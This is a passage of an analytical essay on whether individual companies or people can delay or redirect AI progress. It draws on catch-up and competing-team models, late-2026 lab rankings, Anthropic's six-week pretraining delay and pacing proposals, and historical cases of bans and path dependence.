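Here c is the fraction of the gap that the follower would close by copying in each unit of time. If r is the follower's level as a fraction of the leader's, so that r = B/A, then

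dr/dt = (1 − r)(c − kB)

The follower catches up in percentage terms as long as c is larger than kB, its growth rate without copying. If copying closes 10 per cent of the gap each month, the follower gains on the leader until its own growth exceeds 10 per cent a month, which means doubling about every seven months. After that, it falls behind even though it is still copying.

Hanson can therefore be right about nearly all of history and still be wrong about self-improving AI. Ideas have usually spread faster than any one group could improve on them, but rivals would not have time to copy an AI that improved itself within days. Secrecy makes this more likely because it lowers c.

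### The leading laboratories in late 2026

So far, no company has publicly moved far ahead of the others. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on independent tester Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first, with a score of 65, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked third behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

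Progress on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came in a large jump, but more than one company made it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), and Astra scored 70.3 per cent, or 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

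Other companies have not kept up so well. Meta spent heavily on recruitment, but its Muse Wonder, introduced on 12 October, scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, 21 points below Fable 5.2. Some of the leaders' knowledge evidently spreads slowly, even to a rich competitor.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A lag of months is short compared with the delays in most of the history of invention, but on the local-explosion view it could be far too long for the followers to catch up.

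Laggards catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that sells access to its model also lets its rivals learn from it. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official called this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese work called it one factor among several.

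The second account is more plausible, because Chinese companies have also published methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning technique. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because it passes on what the stronger model can do but not necessarily the methods its makers will use to build the next one.

Distillation also works only on models that rivals can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), one of OpenAI's internal models produced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, which the company published on 4 December. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic or Google has a model as good. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier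 models until its misuse filters improve, so public rankings may become a poorer guide to how good its best models are.

A company that kept its best model private and used it to build the next one would meet two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion, secrecy and reinvestment. Competitors could still learn from staff who left, or from published results that showed what was possible, but they couldn't train on the model's answers. The close race between released models is good evidence that none of them has given one company a decisive lead. It is much weaker evidence about private models, because two projects a week apart would also look evenly matched until shortly before one pulled away.

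## Whether a few people can delay or redirect the trend

Rivals can replace an inventor only if somebody funds their work, and those funders can decide to stop, slow down or build something else. A few dozen company heads and political leaders could halt the training of the most advanced AI models, though determinists think their decisions would change very little.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the future. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where people can put up barriers but the water still reaches the bottom. They expect much the same inventions to appear, in much the same order and form, whatever anyone decides now.

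### Isolated societies and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, the aluminium process and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran within about a month of each other in 1937. They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. These technologies did appear soon after they became possible, but the bicycle did not, and a list of prompt inventions can't show how many others came late. And GPT-4 came promptly because OpenAI had bet on scale before its rivals did.

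Barnett and colleagues offer more interesting evidence from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of America and Europe had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and monumental stone buildings. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure.

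The similarities are real, but the dates are far apart. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and nobody in Mexico seems to have done so until more than two thousand years later. The Aztecs still had no iron tools or ocean-going ships in 1519. The comparison is decent evidence that farming societies tend to develop writing and states eventually, but we can't use it to predict whether a technology will arrive this decade or in a thousand years.

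*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, argues that the order and form of inventions vary too. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist people rather than replace them, so both sides have a commercial interest in the future they predict. His best example is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, and the Maya built a raised road more than 60 miles long though they had no vehicles to use on it. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

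But the wheelbarrow is a less obvious invention than it seems. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years before they adopted it around 1200, roughly a thousand years after the Chinese. This weakens Drago's reply about Mexico but strengthens his general point, since Europe, China and Mexico all knew of the wheel but used it for different things and in a different order.

Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, but even these differ in design. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the cells. Vertebrates have never lost their more awkward arrangement.

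### What bans have achieved

Barnett and colleagues also argue that people cannot hold back a technology that brings large advantages. Catholic rulers failed to control the printing press, and in the 1990s American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

None of these bans stopped a technology from spreading, but some may have slowed it. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised its machinery and built copies in Rhode Island in 1790, about two decades after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. China held back the spread of silk-making for much longer. Romans were buying Chinese silk by the first century BC, but nobody in the Mediterranean world could produce it from silkworms until smugglers brought their eggs to Constantinople around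 AD 550. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible and deny only that people can give up a transformative technology altogether.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it lost little by doing so because it could burn coal and gas instead. Human cloning seems to them a more genuine exception. Scientists cloned a sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But they argue that a cloning programme would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence of how countries would treat technologies with immediate benefits.

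Drago objects that the claim once covered all technologies and now covers only those that give a decisive advantage. He also thinks this makes it impossible to refute, because its defenders can say of any technology people gave up that it was never decisive. This is a real danger, but they can avoid it by judging whether a technology gives a decisive advantage before knowing whether people gave it up.

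Nuclear weapons pass that test, since their military value was obvious by 1945. Their history supports what Barnett and colleagues say about the arrival of a technology, but not what they say about its spread. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, although many more countries could build a bomb. Most of them chose not to because of treaties, alliances and pressure from the existing nuclear powers.

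The two superpowers judged the advantage of biological weapons differently. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history. Determinists can point out that the ban did not stop the Soviet Union, but the United States gave up a whole class of weapons without obvious harm.

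Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal when governments began to subsidise it. In 2000 a few members of the German parliament drafted a law that guaranteed producers a high price for solar electricity for 20 years. Each doubling of the total number of solar panels ever made has cut their price by roughly 20 per cent. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in that total, therefore cut the price by almost nine-tenths. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually, because satellites and remote buildings needed it anyway. But early subsidies paid for doublings that could otherwise have taken decades.

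Drago also accuses determinists of acting as if their view were false. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by recruiting engineers to speed up what they call inevitable. Drago says people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything. This is his weakest argument, because someone can consistently think a technology is certain to arrive and still want it sooner. However, if an engineer can bring the date forward by helping, it will come later if that engineer stays away, so the timing isn't fixed.

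### How competition can look like fate

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a better explanation of why technology sometimes seems to follow a fixed course. In his account, nobody has to want the outcome. Societies adopt different tools, and some of those tools make their users richer or stronger in war. Other societies then copy them, fall behind or get conquered. Over centuries, competition removes most of the alternatives, so the surviving societies seem to have been developing toward the same outcome all along.

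Dafoe's account also implies that societies can still choose their technologies where competition is weak. Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking in the seventeenth century and let their firearms fall far behind Europe's. They could do so because Japan was at peace and no foreign power threatened it. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation. A historian who looked only at the period before 1853 would conclude that a society can choose its weapons, but one who looked at four centuries would disagree. Dafoe thinks much of the dispute over determinism comes from this difference of scale.

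How long a society can refuse a technology depends on how much faster its rivals grow with it. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and one grows by 2 per cent a year without the technology while its rival grows by 5 per cent with it. The rival's economy will be twice as large after 24 years. If AI raised the rival's growth to 30 per cent, this would take less than three years. Determinism about AI is therefore most plausible if AI turns out to be as powerful as its developers hope.

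But competition depends on what people believe about a technology as well as on what it can do. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the argument from competition back to Vinge and warn that it can reinforce itself. If leaders expect the first country with superhuman AI to gain an enormous advantage, they have a reason to race even if they are wrong. Someone who changed that expectation could slow the race without a new treaty.

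Determinism also assumes that civilisation will survive to develop the technology. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched a counterattack if he had reported the missiles as real. If they had, the resulting nuclear war might have ended the development of computers.

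### How long rivals take to fill a gap

For a single company, we can estimate the effect of dropping out. Suppose N independent teams are trying to build the same thing, and each succeeds at a constant rate of r times a year. Together they succeed at a rate of Nr, so the first success takes 1/(Nr) years on average. If the winner vanishes just before it succeeds, N − 1 teams remain. Because the rate is constant, the time they have already spent doesn't help them, and the average wait for the next success is

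1/((N − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, a team working alone would need two years on average. Losing the team that would have finished first would then delay the invention by an average of half a year if there were five teams, or two years if there were two.

However, nobody knows beforehand which team will win. Losing a team chosen in advance delays the invention by an average of 1/((N − 1)r) − 1/(Nr) = 1/(N(N − 1)r). This is much shorter than the average delay from losing the winning team, because the chosen team would probably have lost anyway.

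| Number of teams | Average delay from losing the winner | Average delay from losing a team chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 2.7 months | 8 days |

If the other teams had been copying methods that the lost team published, they slow down as well, and the delay is longer. Suppose the four remaining teams each succeed at a rate of 0.25 a year instead of 0.5. The average wait for the first success is then one year, compared with 0.4 years for the original five teams, so the loss causes a delay of about seven months rather than five weeks.

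Copying also makes the winner look easier to replace than it was, because the others speed up once they have seen it succeed. If each of the other four then succeeds at a rate of four times a year, the second success comes about three weeks after the first. An observer might conclude that the winner brought the invention forward by only three weeks, but without the winner the wait would have been six months.

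Teams that copy one another are not fully independent either. If five companies are pursuing only two independent approaches, each with a rate of 0.5, losing the winning approach causes a two-year delay. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how quickly another team could make up for the loss, unless we also know how much their methods differ.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to make the model better aligned and its weights harder to steal. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than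 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, but he treats its arrival as nearly inevitable. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the reasoning with invented figures. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when a careful company builds it first and 60 per cent when anyone else does, a careful company that stops alone lowers the chance of a good outcome.

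Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that starting a pretraining run six weeks late while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the time gained.

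Two or three days is 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks, so the model implies that more than nine-tenths of the usual progress continues during the delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain how this could happen under a similar measure. Researchers keep finding better training methods even when they can't use them in a large run. When the run starts, it benefits from all of them at once, and the company catches up quickly. Developers can also keep improving their existing models through further training, which may be enough to produce an AI that does research better than people.

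The formula for competing teams also gives a small delay, but for a different reason. If one of five equal teams stopped work for six weeks, the first success would come about a week later on average, because the other four would carry on. With only two teams, it would come about three weeks later.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a company that pauses when rivals are close behind can lose its lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

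The estimate also assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training some new models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, even two days is an overestimate. But the estimate covers only the postponed run, so it leaves out any slowdown from moving the staff and anything Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. If better security prevents a theft, for example, a competitor might lose months.

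According to the group's own modelling, other measures would gain more time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under such rules. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

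| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; 37 days until superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 days or more | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated; 126 days until superintelligence (60-day wait) |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 | About a year |

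A 14-day wait applied to every new model achieves more than a single six-week delay because it repeatedly slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The effect is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from the same group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Whether anyone follows

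A pause by one company might achieve much more by persuading others to slow down than it does directly. If Anthropic's example made an industry-wide limit that delays progress by a year even one percentage point more likely, the expected delay would be 3.7 days, which is more than the direct effect. The example could also do harm if Anthropic fell behind and lost influence, or if politicians took a token delay as a substitute for a real limit.

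Amodei believes a company can influence its competitors by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top." When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he is judging his own strategy, and the practices that spread this way may be the ones that are easy to adopt.

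If one AI company slows down, whether its rivals follow depends on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In such a game, one company's slowdown gives the others no reason to slow down. But if the companies fear an uncontrolled race enough, each would rather slow down as long as the others do too.

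Suppose a company assigns a value of 10 to every company slowing down, 8 to racing while the others slow down, 5 to every company racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. It should slow down if it thinks the probability that the others will do so is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, it should race whatever it expected the others to do. In the first case, anyone who could convince each company that the others would slow down would have great influence. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

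The companies have begun to respond to one another. Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*), though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down two days earlier. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. He proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by delaying a model, but companies would need shared measurements to check whether their rivals had slowed down.

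American companies could not delay the most advanced AI for long on their own. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so even a complete American halt might cause a delay of no more than a year. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies also slowed down because they had less to copy. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

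Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the competition because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The gap in months is a guide to how soon China would catch up if American companies stopped, and the gap in computing power is a guide to whether those companies could pull ahead again.

### Choices that stuck

Barnett and colleagues also think that economics determines what form AI will take. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms by themselves. They conclude that AI which replaces workers will beat AI which assists them. This would be right if the more efficient design always won, but some designs win because they came first.

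Steam railways would have come without George Stephenson, but their tracks might well have had a different width. He built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, close to the width of the colliery lines he knew. Isambard Kingdom Brunel laid the Great Western Railway at just over 7 feet. When a government commission compared the two widths in 1845, Brunel's trains were faster and steadier, but the commission recommended Stephenson's width because Britain had about 1,900 miles of it and only about 270 of Brunel's. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's width.

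Japan's electricity supply is still divided because of two purchases in the 1890s. Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. After the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only about one gigawatt of power, the limit of the converters between the two systems.

Admiral Hyman Rickover had a similar influence on nuclear power. He chose reactors cooled by ordinary water under pressure for the US Navy's submarines, partly because they were compact. He then oversaw the first large American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957 and used the same kind of reactor. Manufacturers already knew how to build these reactors, and most of the world's reactors now use the same design or a similar one. The economist Robin Cowan has argued that other designs might have been better for power stations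 if they had received as much early investment.

An inferior design can keep its lead for a long time because its makers have more experience producing it. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts a design's cost by 20 per cent, and one design has had three more doublings than its rival. Its cost is then 51 per cent of what it would be at the rival's level of cumulative production. A rival that would be 30 per cent cheaper at equal cumulative production still costs more today, and few customers will pay extra to help it catch up.

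Drago hopes to use this effect in favour of AI that assists people. He thinks its makers can improve it faster at first because they have more customers, but must hurry because people who lose their jobs can't buy it. But software is much easier to replace than railway track, and many companies can already switch from one AI model to another within days, so his plan works only if assistants stay competitive after the head start is gone.

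Not every familiar standard is an inferior design that survived, either. The QWERTY keyboard of the 1870s is the most famous supposed case, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that much of the evidence for a faster layout came from tests connected with that layout's inventor, August Dvorak.

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity systems grew and concluded that people can shape a technology most easily while it is young. Later, the money, skills and careers invested in it give it what he called "momentum". Before the First World War, London had dozens of small electricity companies that used ten different frequencies between them. In Chicago, with much the same equipment available, the businessman Samuel Insull had merged his competitors into one large system. Local politics and Insull himself each explain part of the difference. London's arrangement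 lasted only until Britain built a national grid around 1930, so the difference disappeared within about a generation.

Other historians look for individual influence further back. Drago cites Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics and traces modern growth to ideas as well as to coal and colonies. Mokyr argues that thinkers such as Francis Bacon mattered because they persuaded others that useful knowledge was worth seeking and sharing. If he is right, the people who most influenced invention need not have been inventors. But it is even harder to say who could have replaced Bacon than who could have replaced Edison, because nobody can say exactly when a society's attitudes changed.

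Historians can be more definite about the leaders of single projects. General Leslie Groves ran the American atomic bomb project, and Robert Norris called him its "indispensable man". Within days of his appointment in September 1942, Groves had obtained the highest priority for scarce materials and bought the land for a uranium plant. He later chose Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos over the objections of security officers. If Groves had refused the job, someone else would have taken it, and physicists would certainly have built a bomb eventually. But the first test took place in July 1945, and the United States planned to invade Japan in November. If a less forceful general had finished four months later, the invasion might have begun before a bomb was ready.
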